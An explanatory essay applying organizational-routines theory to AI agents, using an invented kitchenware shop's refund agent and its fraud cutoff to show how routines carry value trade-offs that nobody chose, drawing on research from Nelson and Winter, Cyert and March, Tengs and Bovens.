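# AI agents as organizational routines that carry values nobody chose

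## Routines, AI agents and trade-offs that nobody decided on

An organizational routine is a repeated, recognizable pattern of interdependent actions that several actors in an organization carry out, such as hiring someone, setting a price, collecting the garbage or paying a refund. Routines make up a large part of a firm's daily work. Firms have begun to hand some of them to AI agents, language models that use tools to carry out multi-step work under instructions, with limited human input at each step. A routine that sorts cases gives up some of one good for more of another, such as speed for care or profit for fairness, whether people or AI agents perform it. The rate of exchange is a value trade-off, and it applies to every case even if nobody in the firm decided on it.

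In an invented example, a customer tells an online kitchenware shop that a casserole dish arrived cracked, attaches a photograph and asks for her 60 dollars back. Until last year a clerk would have handled the message. Now an AI agent reads it, looks up the order and the customer's earlier claims, estimates the probability of fraud, and pays or refuses. Its instructions include the line "refuse if the probability of fraud is above 0.2". The agent applies that line several hundred times a week, and nobody now at the shop knows where the 0.2 came from. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, has added agents of this kind to its customer service product, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

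### The idea, the performance and the paperwork

The routine owes much of its place in economics to Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, who defined routines as "regular and predictable behavior patterns of firms". They used the word loosely, much as a programmer uses "program", so that it could cover the habits of a whole company or the skill of one employee. (They also described a routine as a truce between groups whose interests conflict.)

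In 2003, Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland, who study organizations by watching people work, distinguished the idea of a routine from its performance. The idea, which they called the ostensive aspect, is the routine in principle. At the shop it might be "we refund broken goods unless something looks off". The performance, or performative aspect, is what particular people do at a particular time and place, such as handling the casserole claim on a Tuesday afternoon. The shop also has a refund policy on its website, a fraud-scoring program and a file of instructions for the agent. Researchers call such documents and software "artifacts". In *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, Feldman, Pentland and colleagues complain of a "long-standing and persistent confusion" between these artifacts and the routine itself.

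The confusion matters here because a written policy and the actual practice can make different trade-offs. The shop's policy page may promise generosity while its handling of claims is strict. The difference does not always show in the paperwork. Lucy Suchman's 1983 study of an office procedure, which Feldman and colleagues retell, followed a filing task with seven clearly defined steps. In practice the work soon departed from those steps, and the staff used their judgment to make the finished file look as if they had followed them. Nelson and Winter had a related reason for not equating a firm's routines with its records. They argued that organizations remember mainly by doing, and that formal records hold only part of what the members know.

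### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use when accomplishing a task", rather than following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person.

Five parts of the set-up matter for trade-offs:

- The model is the trained language model itself.
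- The instructions are the standing text under which the model works. In Anthropic's example of an agent that files travel expenses, they might tell it to flag anything over a hundred dollars.
- Memory is whatever persists from one session to the next.
- Tools are the services that the agent can operate. Without access to the payment system, the shop's agent could recommend a refund but could not pay one.
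- Checks are the points at which a person or another program can stop or approve an action.

Engineers often use the word "harness" for everything that surrounds the model. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its state and affects things outside itself. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out that the same model can behave very differently with different prompts, tools and memory. So knowing which model the shop uses is not enough to predict how its agent will treat customers.

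Memory reaches the model by several routes. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing agent memory, distinguishes rule files such as AGENTS.md, which the software loads in full before the agent starts, from ordinary files, which have no effect until the agent opens them. A refund rule in a rule file is therefore available to the model for every claim, but the agent may never open an ordinary file containing the same rule. Other systems search an outside store for relevant fragments while the agent works. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) proposes extracting small units of procedure from company documents, having people govern them, and letting agents retrieve them on the job. A small trial in purchasing suggested that this can help agents keep to policy.

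An agent with these parts can perform the shop's whole refund routine. But *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such workflows lack the human memory and on-the-spot repair that keep ordinary routines going.

### The trade-off inside a cutoff

The agent can err by paying a fraudster's refund claim, at a cost F, or by refusing an honest customer's, at a cost D. F is mostly money. D includes the lost customer, the bad review, and whatever weight the shop gives to wronging someone who told the truth. The reasoning that follows comes from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which notes that such costs need not be monetary.

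Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Paying is a mistake only if the claim is fraudulent, so its expected cost is p × F. Refusing is a mistake only if the claim is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × D. The agent should pay as long as

p × F ≤ (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to p / (1 − p) ≤ D / F.

At the cutoff the two sides are equal. For the shop's cutoff of 0.2, the left side is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, so an agent with that cutoff treats refusing an honest customer as one quarter as bad as paying a fraudster. Of ten claims exactly at the cutoff, eight would be honest and two fraudulent. If paying all ten is as good as refusing all ten, then eight wronged customers weigh the same as two successful frauds.

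If the cutoff moves to 0.5, the ratio becomes 0.5 / 0.5, or 1, and the two mistakes count equally. The weight on an honest customer would then have gone up fourfold, even if the shop hadn't changed its policy page or the wording of its replies. The change affects claims with a fraud probability between the two cutoffs. Given a hundred claims with a fraud probability of 0.3, the agent with the higher cutoff pays them all, while the agent with the lower cutoff refuses them all, turning away seventy honest customers to stop thirty frauds.

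| Cutoff | D / F | Implied cost of refusing an honest customer, if paying a fraudster costs 60 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/9 | about 7 dollars |
| 0.2 | 1/4 | 15 dollars |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 dollars |
| 0.8 | 4 | 240 dollars |

The figures in the last column are implied weights, meaning the importance of a consideration as inferred from decisions, regardless of what anyone at the shop believes or would say. Elkan shows that only the ratio of the two costs affects the decisions, so we cannot tell from the cutoff alone whether the shop cares a great deal about both mistakes or very little about either. The implied weights are also correct only if the estimates of p are accurate. If only one in ten of the claims that score 0.2 is fraudulent, the true ratio is one ninth and the shop is harsher than its own rule suggests.

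A single cutoff for all claims also hides a trade-off between customers. Suppose that F is roughly the price of the item. With the cutoff at 0.2, refusing an honest customer then counts as a 5-dollar harm on a 20-dollar pan and a 100-dollar harm on a 400-dollar mixer. That could be reasonable, since the second customer loses more money. In Elkan's example of card payments, however, the harm of refusing an honest customer is a flat 20 dollars, for the customer's annoyance. Refusing a fraud gains the bank 20 dollars, and approving an honest payment earns it 2 percent of the amount. On those figures the bank should refuse a 100-dollar payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15 percent, and a 1,000-dollar payment once it passes just under 4 percent. Whoever typed a single number into the shop's instructions took a position on how the harm of a wrong refusal varies with price, very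 likely without noticing.

Sending doubtful claims to a person doesn't remove the trade-off either. Suppose a review costs 5 dollars of staff time and the reviewer is always right, with F at 60 dollars and D at 15. The agent should then pay without review up to a probability of about 0.08, refuse without review from about 0.67, and send everything in between to the reviewer. These limits still depend on D and F, and now also on the cost of a review.

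Many agents have no number in their instructions. An agent might be told to "refuse claims that look suspicious", which gives it discretion to decide the cases that the written rule does not settle. It will still pay some claims and refuse others, so there is a boundary somewhere, and in principle the same arithmetic applies to it. But the boundary is harder to find, and it may shift from one claim to the next.

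### How a trade-off comes to be unchosen

An unchosen value is a trade-off in effect that nobody with authority over it has compared with the alternatives, or that nobody has reviewed since the reasons for it stopped applying. The shop's 0.2 could have become an unchosen value in three ways.

Possibly nobody ever considered the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Software is full of default values. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation of a free machine-learning library, says that its yes-or-no classifiers use a hard-coded cutoff of 0.5 and that such rules are "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". In the same document, tuning a model to an insurance company's own measure of value lowers the cutoff to about 0.02, at which a false alarm counts about one forty-ninth as much as a miss. *The What-If Tool* (2019) presents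 a program for probing models, which makes the weighting more visible by letting the user enter a ratio for how much the two mistakes count. The ratio is 1.0 unless the user changes it. A developer who accepts either default has weighted the two mistakes equally, perhaps without thinking about it.

People do this too. Nelson and Winter wrote that in skilled behavior, options "are selected, but they are not deliberately chosen". Later researchers dispute how automatic routines are. *Beyond Routines as Things* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2016) stresses the effort and reflection that go into repeating a routine, but it also allows that people may keep a new variation for reasons they never put into words, such as that it is easier, more familiar or more fun. On either view, a clerk can settle into a way of treating doubtful claims that no manager considered.

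Or someone may have chosen the 0.2 for reasons that no longer apply. Suppose the founder set it when the shop was months from insolvency and had no nearby competitor. Each fraudulent payout hurt the shop badly, and refused customers mostly came back. The shop now makes a comfortable profit and loses refused customers to a rival, so F has fallen and D has risen, but the cutoff has not changed. (A drop in the amount of fraud would not by itself be a reason to change the cutoff, because it should be reflected in the estimates of p, which Elkan gives a formula for correcting.) Nelson and Winter give the example of a skill that no longer fits its setting when an American driver in England meets oncoming traffic and swerves to the right.

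The remaining possibility is that someone outside the firm made the choice. The 0.2 might have come with a product whose vendor thought carefully about its customers in general but not about this shop. The developer of the underlying model also makes choices. Anthropic describes putting Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewarding it for pausing to ask instead of assuming. It reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, and suggests that this reflects the training. How often to interrupt a person is a trade-off between that person's time and the risk of a mistake, and a firm that uses the model adopts the developer's answer. If the firm checks that answer against its own needs and keeps it, the firm has chosen the trade-off.

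Real cases will often mix these. A vendor may ship a library's default without considering it, in which case nobody at either company has.

### Why unchosen does not mean bad

Most of the trade-offs in any sizable organization are probably unchosen, and most of those probably do little harm. Top management in a large firm could not inspect every detail if it tried. A cutoff of 0.5 is right for a firm whose two kinds of mistake cost the same, even if nobody chose it. A vendor that has seen refund claims from a thousand shops may set a better cutoff than a manager who has seen one shop's. Habits that survive years of use have usually had some correction along the way. Nelson and Winter include effectiveness in their definition of a skill, which is "ordinarily effective relative to its objectives" in the context where it normally occurs. They add that attention can do damage, since a performer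 who starts to think about each movement often performs worse.

The weak point in this defense is the phrase about context. A good record under old conditions is weak evidence about new ones. Nelson and Winter themselves ask whether businesspeople notice when market conditions change, and whether they had tried enough of the options even before that. If not, they write, the fact that their decisions are skilled is "not entirely reassuring". An unchosen value may be good, but nobody has checked whether it is.

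To examine its refund rule, the shop would have to ask how the rule came to balance the sales staff's wish to keep customers against the finance staff's wish to stop losses, and whether that balance survived the move from clerks to an agent. The number might be in the agent's instructions, the vendor's software or the model's training. It may have outlasted its reasons by years, and nobody would look for a better one until something went visibly wrong. With enough of the agent's decisions, an analyst could estimate how much weight it has actually been giving honest customers. An ordinary audit probably wouldn't detect this. The shop would then have to decide whether to write the trade-off down, who should set it, and when to review it.

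## How routines settle conflicts inside a firm

The shop's refund rule can work even if sales and finance never agreed on how to balance their goals. Richard Cyert and James March doubted that firms reach such agreements. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), a founding work of research on how companies make decisions, they described the firm as a coalition of groups that continue to want different things. They wrote that "people (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) treats this as one of their key ideas. Cyert and March used the term "quasi-resolution of conflict" to describe how people in such a firm find ways to act without settling their disagreements.

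### Goals that nobody weighs together

A firm settles much of its internal conflict by dividing labor among departments. The shop makes finance responsible for refund losses and sales responsible for complaints, and each department looks for a sensible answer to its own part of the problem. Researchers call this local rationality. Neither department needs to know how many dollars of fraud the shop should tolerate to keep an honest customer, because neither is responsible for both problems.

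Departments also stop looking once results are good enough. Their aspiration level is the level they treat as satisfactory, usually based on past results or on what similar firms achieve. Suppose finance is content with any cutoff up to 0.5, since refund losses then stay within budget, and sales is content with any cutoff down to 0.2, since complaints then stay tolerable. If the shop started with a generous cutoff of 0.7, finance would press for lower values until the cutoff reached 0.5. If it started with a strict cutoff of 0.05, sales would press for higher values until the cutoff reached 0.2. Both departments would be satisfied in either case, but honest customers count for four times as much at the higher cutoff, only because the shop started from a different place.

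If no cutoff satisfies both departments, the firm can attend to the goals in turn. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, repeat Cyert and March's example of a company that is pressed to "smooth production" and to satisfy its customers, and deals with first one and then the other. At the shop, finance might lower the cutoff after a bad quarter for fraud, and sales might raise it after a run of angry reviews. Henrich Greve wrote in 2008 that this lets decision makers treat goals as constraints to satisfy in some order, "rather than as tradeoffs that need to be weighed against each other". *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, cites his study among the evidence that firms react to poor results on a lower-priority goal only when a higher-priority one is going well.

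The order isn't always this simple. The same review describes a 2019 study of airline fleet changes by Gaba and Greve, which found that airlines responded more strongly to poor safety results when profits were low. Gaba and Greve attribute this to the risk that an accident could put an already struggling airline out of business. If so, the weight airlines gave to safety depended on their profits, a rule they would probably not adopt as written policy.

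Spare money keeps a firm's goals from conflicting. In a good year the shop can pay many doubtful claims and still meet its loss budget, so finance has no reason to object. The disagreement returns when the money runs out. Cyert and March called such spare resources slack, and they did not think managers built it up on purpose to prevent conflict.

Some trade-offs get into a routine because someone promised them in exchange for support on another matter. Cyert and March observed that members of a coalition often win each other's support with commitments about policy, and Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins a working majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. Something similar could happen at the shop if the head of sales agreed to a new warehouse system in return for a promise that refunds under 30 dollars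 would go through without questions. The people who agreed to that refund rule would have done so to settle the warehouse question.

These routines can be sensible. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, used a computer model to study organizations with many performance goals. When the goals were only weakly related, the simulated organizations tended to stop changing, because hardly any change improved results on every goal at once. They started changing again when they ignored some goals, divided them among units or pursued them one at a time. Evidence from real firms partly supports this. According to *Content and process*, Obloj and Sengul (2020) found that the more goals a firm pursued, the less likely it was to improve on any one of them, though this held for market share, cost and exports but not for revenue or margins.

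In Cyert and March's words, a firm's procedures for resolving conflict "do not reduce all goals to a common dimension". A firm can have good reasons for never putting its goals on one scale, but then nobody learns how much of one goal it gives up for another.

### The routine as a truce

People whose goals lose out in this process still have to perform the routine every day. Nelson and Winter argued that they go along with it because routine operation amounts to a "comprehensive truce". Supervisors and staff, like rival executives, carry on with the usual amount of work and griping, and nobody demands a major change in the truce's terms.

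The terms often differ from the official rules. In one of their examples, the working day officially runs from 9:00 to 5:00, but very little productive work happens before 9:30 or after 4:45. Colleagues plan around this, so somebody who suddenly kept the official hours could disrupt the work. In another, some store clerks would ignore customers if the manager never checked on them, but occasional checks keep the problem within limits. How much attention a customer gets therefore depends on how often the manager walks past, which the manager may never have thought of as a decision about service.

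Because so much of a truce is unwritten, members learn its terms from past incidents, and they watch each other for signs of a breach. An innocent proposal can look like an attack. If a finance analyst at the shop offered to recalculate the refund cutoff, the sales staff might suspect an attempt to tighten it and refuse, even if the new number would have been kinder to customers. Nelson and Winter expected members to rebuff harmless actions for this sort of reason, and to drop sensible ideas of their own that others might find "provocative". Changes that look obvious and easy to an outsider may then be impossible. (Whether the parties would do better to write the terms down is a separate question.)

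Nelson and Winter supported this account with everyday examples rather than data, and they allowed that the fear of breaking a truce holds some organizations back more than others. Later fieldwork supports the idea that internal politics affects which routines people change. Nigam, Huising and Golden (2016) observed an effort to make the work around surgery more efficient at seven hospitals in Ontario. The hospitals' choice of which routines to change depended partly on the job-related goals of the people with authority over those routines.

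### Solving problems and governing people

Coriat and Dosi (1995), in *Learning How to Govern and Learning How to Solve Problems*, argue that the technical and political sides of a routine are hard to separate. The same routine holds knowledge about how to do the work and controls the people who do it. Coriat and Dosi complain that economists who built on Nelson and Winter had mostly studied the knowledge and neglected the truce.

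Their main example is the factory system that the American engineer Frederick Taylor promoted in the early twentieth century. Before Taylor, many owners left production to skilled workers, who hired their own helpers. Because only these workers knew how long a job should take, they could work slowly without the owner being able to prove it. Taylor's followers timed each movement, divided jobs into small standard tasks and had a planning department assign them. Pay rose with the number of pieces, and foremen watched the work. The new procedures were efficient for making large volumes of standard goods, but they also took away the knowledge that had given skilled workers bargaining power. Workers resisted, for instance at the Watertown Arsenal, a US Army plant. An engineer who read one of Taylor's instruction cards years later would learn a good method for machining a part, but not that skilled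 workers had lost control of the pace of work.

Toyota's system combines the same two functions differently. A worker who spots a defect has both the right and the duty to stop the whole production line. This gives up some output now for better quality, and leaves more to the worker's judgment than Taylor would have allowed. But every stop also lights up a panel above the line, so supervisors can see at once where the trouble is. Taiichi Ohno, who designed the system, called this "management by eyes".

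Coriat and Dosi compare simplified types of American and Japanese factory, so their work illustrates the double role of routines but does not establish how general it is. They describe firms as "highly idiosyncratic, specific and inertial compromises between different functions", including control, incentives and learning. If they are right, someone who changes a step for purely technical reasons may alter a compromise between groups without knowing it existed. Software and forms can have this effect too. *Artefacts and the Dynamics of Truces in Organizational Routines*, a case study that followed a newly introduced artifact for 33 months, starts from the observation that people may use such artifacts to coordinate their work or to serve their own interests.

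### Two companies under strain

Truces are easiest to see when they fail. In *When Truces Collapse* (2010), Mark Zbaracki and Mark Bergen studied how a manufacturing company adjusted its prices over time. The sales and marketing groups interpreted the market differently. While price changes were minor, both groups could keep their interpretations and the routine worked. When the company considered major changes, the groups' hidden conflict over information and interests became an open fight.

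The two groups had kept the peace without agreeing about the market. This suggests, though Zbaracki and Bergen did not show it, that a firm could change a trade-off a great deal in small steps without its groups ever arguing about it. A price cut of 10 percent might start a fight where ten cuts of 1 percent, spread over several years, would not.

Changing a price is also expensive in itself, so even a firm without internal conflict would have reason to leave a tolerable price alone. Zbaracki, Ritson and colleagues, in *Managerial and Customer Costs of Price Adjustment*, measured what price changes cost a large American industrial manufacturer. The time managers spent gathering information, deciding and explaining the decision cost more than six times as much as physical tasks such as printing new price lists. Explaining the changes to customers and negotiating with them cost more than twenty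 times as much as the physical tasks.

Alessi, an Italian company known for designer kettles and corkscrews, is a more hopeful case. Its routine for developing new products has to serve both good design and efficiency, which often conflict. A truce in which everyone plays their usual part helps little here, because those parts don't settle which goal should give way. Salvato and Rerup (2018), in *Routine Regulation*, traced how people at Alessi achieved both goals within the same routine. They identified three kinds of action, which they called splicing, activating and repressing, terms also used in genetics. Roughly, people adjusted parts of the routine as they went, making room for one goal without permanently giving up the other.

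So Alessi had no single weight for design that an analyst could have looked up. The people performing the routine kept adjusting the balance, which took skill and attention, and perhaps also a company where everybody already accepted that design mattered. Alessi is only one company, and an unusual one. Spencer, Salvato and Rerup (2023), in *Routine regulation as a source for managing conflict within alliances*, have since applied the idea to the partnership between the carmakers Fiat and Tata. They argue that earlier work on contracts and formal authority overlooked what individuals do to manage such conflicts.

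### What many separate settlements add up to

A firm with fifty routines may trade off the same two goods at fifty different rates. Few firms publish enough for an outsider to calculate these rates. The best-known measurements come from public policy, where American hospitals, regulators and lawmakers have all had to decide how much to spend to prevent early deaths.

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 measures, from vaccinations to limits on pollution. They adjusted the figures to common definitions where they could and calculated each measure's net cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive cost 99 billion dollars per life-year. The median was 42,000 dollars overall, but 19,000 for medical care, 48,000 for preventing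 injuries and 2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. The median also differed by agency. It was 23,000 dollars for rules from the Federal Aviation Administration and 7.6 million for rules from the Environmental Protection Agency.

Someone with a single budget who wanted only to save as many years of life as possible would keep moving money until the next life-year cost the same everywhere. Yet at the medians, the money that buys one life-year through toxin control could buy about 147 through medical spending. The medians are only illustrative, because the best allocation depends on the cost of the next life-year rather than the typical one. Large gaps therefore suggest that nobody with authority over the whole budget compared the parts.

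Tengs and Graham (1996), in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, estimated how many deaths resulted from the gaps. The United States was spending about $21.4 billion a year on the 185 measures with enough data, and preventing about 56,700 deaths. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective mix of measures would have prevented about 60,200 more.

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, objected in 2002 that many of the most expensive toxin controls on the 1995 list had never taken effect. The medians therefore include proposals as well as measures in use, and exaggerate how unevenly the country actually spent. This objection applies less to the estimate of lost lives, because Tengs and Graham accounted for how far each measure was in use. Counting only deaths also undervalues pollution rules, which prevent illness and protect wildlife too.

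Saving as many years of life as possible is not everyone's only goal. Unlike a patient who agrees to an operation, a family living downwind of a factory never agreed to breathe its benzene, and many people think society should spend more to prevent harms of that kind. Some laws reflect a similar view. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set its main air-quality standards to protect health without regard to cost, so a high cost per life-year there partly reflects a decision by elected officials.

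Consent and law can explain part of the gap between medicine and pollution control. They explain less of the variation among measures of the same kind, and Tengs and colleagues found enormous variation within categories as well as between them. In one sense, nobody may have chosen even the gap between categories. Congress wrote the main aviation and clean-air statutes in different decades and may have thought hard about each, but it never voted on whether saving a year of life should cost more than three hundred times as much under one as under the other.

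## What changes when an AI agent performs the routine

Sales and finance at the shop can tolerate a refund rule they never agreed on, partly because the clerks who apply it know how much leeway each department allows. An AI agent that takes over the work is given the rule but may not have that knowledge. Research on human routines helps predict the result only to the extent that agents resemble those routines.

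### The case for calling an agent a routine

The idea that a technology can be a kind of routine predates AI agents. Swanson, in *Technology as Routine Capability*, drew on theories of social practice to connect tools to the patterns of action that people carry out with them. An agent fits this idea better than a hammer or a database, because it carries out much of the pattern itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent's work on a task as a path, the sequence of steps it took on that occasion. In customer service, the agent might open a ticket, find the customer's account, write a reply, compare it with company policy and send it. Most of the paths at the shop would look alike and together form a repeated, recognizable pattern.

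But a routine also needs several actors, so it is more accurate to call the shop's agent one performer of the refund routine, along with the customer, the warehouse and whoever in finance reconciles the payments.

The claim is stronger for groups of agents. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Canhui Liu of University College London points out that such groups divide work into roles, combine partial results and produce things that no single agent produced. Their logs may record repeated cycles of planning, retrieving, solving and checking, in more detail than researchers can usually get about people. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) also treats routines as the units of behavior that managers of agents should oversee.

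Agents also keep their memory in documents, as firms partly do. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reprints a default instruction file in which agents read that they "wake up fresh each session" and rely on two kinds of file for continuity. One holds daily notes of what happened, and the other holds what the agent thought worth keeping longer.

### What holds the pattern in place

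Liu nevertheless calls agents only a "partial organizational analogue", because different things keep the pattern going in agents than in people. A clerk applies the refund rule because she wants to keep her job, colleagues taught her how strict to be, and she may have to answer for a bad decision. An agent applies it because of its prompts, memory, tools and permissions. If someone deletes the rule from the prompt, the agent may stop applying it the same day, whereas clerks might carry on for months out of habit.

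*Reliable agent engineering* draws less of a distinction here because it treats designing a reward for an agent as conceptually equivalent to finding the right signal to motivate a worker. But the shop's agent has no wages to lose or colleagues to embarrass.

Liu's evidence addresses the narrower question of how best to organize a group of agents. A simulation of 8,000 invented office tasks compared seven arrangements, from a single agent to a committee that debates in ordinary prose. Liu scored each arrangement on the quality of its results and its chance of success, with a penalty for overhead such as passing information between agents. Groups that shared a common record of the task and groups whose structure adapted to the task did better than the single agent. Chains, hierarchies and committees did worse. The ranking partly reflects Liu's built-in assumption that handoffs add more overhead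 when tasks are ambiguous or tightly connected.

Runs with real language models only partly matched the earlier results. On tasks such as software repair and legal review, a single commercial model scored about 81 for efficiency, compared with 54 for the adaptive arrangement and 45 for the shared record. The shared record gave slightly better answers but required much more coordination. Liu ran each arrangement only twelve times with commercial models, on small tasks.

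These results suggest that handoffs between agents can lose more than they gain, and that the loss can be measured from logs. No people took part, so the results don't show whether prompts play the same role for agents as motives do for people. The claim that they do rests on what we know about how agents work. It is convincing but limited, because we can't use it to predict how an agent will treat the shop's customers.

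It does suggest that the agent will have trouble learning unwritten knowledge, such as the terms of a truce. The system in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* extracts procedures from PDF documents, and the paper leaves other sources of a firm's knowledge to future work. The shop's PDFs probably don't mention that sales will complain if a regular customer gets a refusal in December.

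Agents may not receive written knowledge either. *Memorix* examined 48 tasks, each linked to a record of earlier work. Agents sometimes needed extra rounds of searching to get the relevant record, and on some tasks they never got it.

### Procedures built into software

Firms had trouble turning documents into behavior long before they had AI agents. In *Designing routines*, Pentland and Feldman (2008) used a failed software implementation to show the "folly of designing artifacts, while hoping for patterns of action". A manager can design a form or a program, but the people who use it may not act as the manager intended.

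An agent solves part of this problem, because the software can load the rule directly into the agent's instructions. But the agent still has to interpret the rule, and the people around it will adapt to what it does. If customers discover that calling a cracked dish "dangerous" gets them a faster refund, more of them will use the word.

In *Artifacts at the centre of routines*, Luciana D'Adderio (2011), who studies technology in manufacturing firms, argues that researchers went too far in treating documents and software as things people are free to ignore. She explains that people can in theory bypass a program's controls but seldom do. They come to see its categories as the normal way to do things. Colleagues depend on the data it produces, so anyone who avoids it risks having their work ignored. The software also makes non-compliance easier to spot, and changing it takes time and programming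 skills that users often lack. She calls the result the "power of default".

The defaults tend to favor somebody. In one firm that D'Adderio studied, the software organized a product's parts in a parent-child hierarchy that matched the design engineers' view and clashed with the production engineers' way of classifying them. D'Adderio also found that when a global manufacturer used a computer model to copy production routines from one unit to another, the model brought the first unit's assumptions with it. Those assumptions shaped work at the second unit, though the model also changed as people there used it. A vendor's refund agent could likewise bring the shop a truce between two departments of some other company.

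Such effects depend on the program's surroundings as well as the program itself. Glaser, Valadao and Hannigan (2021), in *Algorithms and Routine Dynamics*, accept that algorithms make decisions and encode their designers' intentions, but place each algorithm in a larger assemblage of theories, tools, people and practices. The same refund agent could treat customers more harshly in a shop where staff ignore complaints than in one where they read them.

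Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021) distinguish technologies by whether they take over developing the protocol, selecting the action, or both. At the shop, software could apply a manager's cutoff to each claim, or it could recommend a cutoff and leave each claim to a clerk. An agent told to "keep fraud low and customers happy" does both, because it has to work out a rule before it can follow one. Nobody at the shop has then decided how much fraud the agent should accept to avoid a wrongful refusal. Many firms will probably use a mixture, since *Competing With Smart Machines* (2025) argues that partial automation is more likely than full automation.

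### When people bend the rule

A clerk who applies a rule every day learns where it goes wrong and makes exceptions. Those exceptions can greatly change the trade-off, even though the written rule stays the same.

In the earlier example, the shop's cutoff would refuse all hundred claims with a fraud probability of 0.3, though seventy of them are honest. Suppose the clerk recognizes some customers, or notices that a mismatched address only means someone has moved. She pays forty of the honest claims and, by mistake, five of the fraudulent ones. The shop then replaces her with an agent that applies the cutoff exactly.

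| | Honest customers refused | Frauds stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk who makes exceptions | 30 | 25 |
| Agent that applies the cutoff exactly | 70 | 30 |

The agent refuses forty more honest customers than the clerk did and stops five more frauds. The shop's own implied weights put a wrongful refusal at 15 dollars and a successful fraud at 60, so the extra refusals cost 600 dollars, while stopping the extra frauds saves only 300. The clerk did better by the same weights because she knew things about the customers that the fraud score left out.

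Her exceptions could also show the shop that something is wrong. After making forty of them, she might tell her manager that the score is unfair to people who have moved. An agent that applies the cutoff exactly makes no exceptions, so the shop can't learn of the problem this way.

But repair can also hide a bad rule. If the clerk pays quietly and tidies up the file afterward, like the office staff in Suchman's study, the manager sees few complaints and concludes that the cutoff works. Replacing her with an AI agent might then expose the problem, but only through complaints from customers the rule has harmed.

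*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces a change of this kind at two Dutch government agencies over several decades. At one, officials who awarded student grants once judged each applicant personally and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. After a new law in 1986, the computer made the decisions, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

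Speeding fines changed in the same way. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign was missing. From 1990, a new system, increasingly based on cameras, imposed fixed fines, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

The discretion officials had before automation sometimes led to unfair decisions. The head of the grants department saw one student arrive by car and decided that he could pay for his own education. Officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. No legislature had approved the trade-offs in these decisions, and a computer that cannot see how students arrive will not repeat the first decision. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research showing that the legal quality of decisions rose when expert systems fully supported them.

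Discretion in these agencies moved to the system designers, who had to decide what vague terms in the law meant and how to turn them into steps for a computer. The designers of the grants system built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. Politicians approved the new regulations and the spending on computers, but no one explicitly debated whether the overall change was desirable. So even a government can change how it weighs individual circumstances against uniform treatment without anyone choosing the change as a whole.

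Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and they leave open whether it applies to work such as teaching or nursing. Handling refunds is more like processing grants than like nursing, but customers have no administrative court that can correct the shop's designers.

Some critics of algorithms think the problem goes beyond occasional exceptions. Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond (2020), in *Insights from "the machine stops" to better understand rational assumptions*, use a short story by E. M. Forster to examine algorithmic decisions in terms of formal rationality, the pursuit of correct results by calculation and fixed rules. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021), in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, develop the idea by contrasting "reckoning" with judgment. Values can enter reckoning only as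 fixed inputs that someone supplied beforehand, whereas judgment includes working out which values matter in the case at hand.

Their example is the COVID-19 pandemic. In some countries, they write, figures such as the infection rate and hospital capacity determined the measures, while elsewhere people kept questioning the data and weighing the social and economic consequences. They fear that people will mistake reckoning for judgment and gradually stop exercising judgment themselves.

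Jemielniak makes a related argument about firms in *The Optimization Trap*. He thinks AI often makes important decisions less rational even as its predictions improve, because it succeeds at something narrower than the firm needs. For instance, even with a perfectly calibrated fraud score, a shop would still have to decide how many honest customers to refuse in order to stop one fraud. Both arguments are conceptual, and neither essay measures how often the loss occurs.

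### Agents with discretion of their own

The Dutch computers followed rules that designers had specified in advance. The analogy is weaker for language-model agents because, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* defines them, the model determines the actions, their order and their number during the work. If a customer explains that her address doesn't match because she moved out after a divorce, an older fraud program may have no field for the explanation, but a language model can take it into account. It might even raise a consideration that nobody at the shop had listed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that values enter only as fixed inputs.

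Front-line decisions therefore involve some discretion again, but no employee exercises it. When the instruction is "refuse claims that look suspicious", the agent's idea of suspicious comes from a combination of the developer's training, the vendor's settings, the shop's instructions and whatever the agent finds in its memory. Models also have default preferences, which may differ from the shop's. The shop can no longer learn about itself by asking a clerk why she was lenient.

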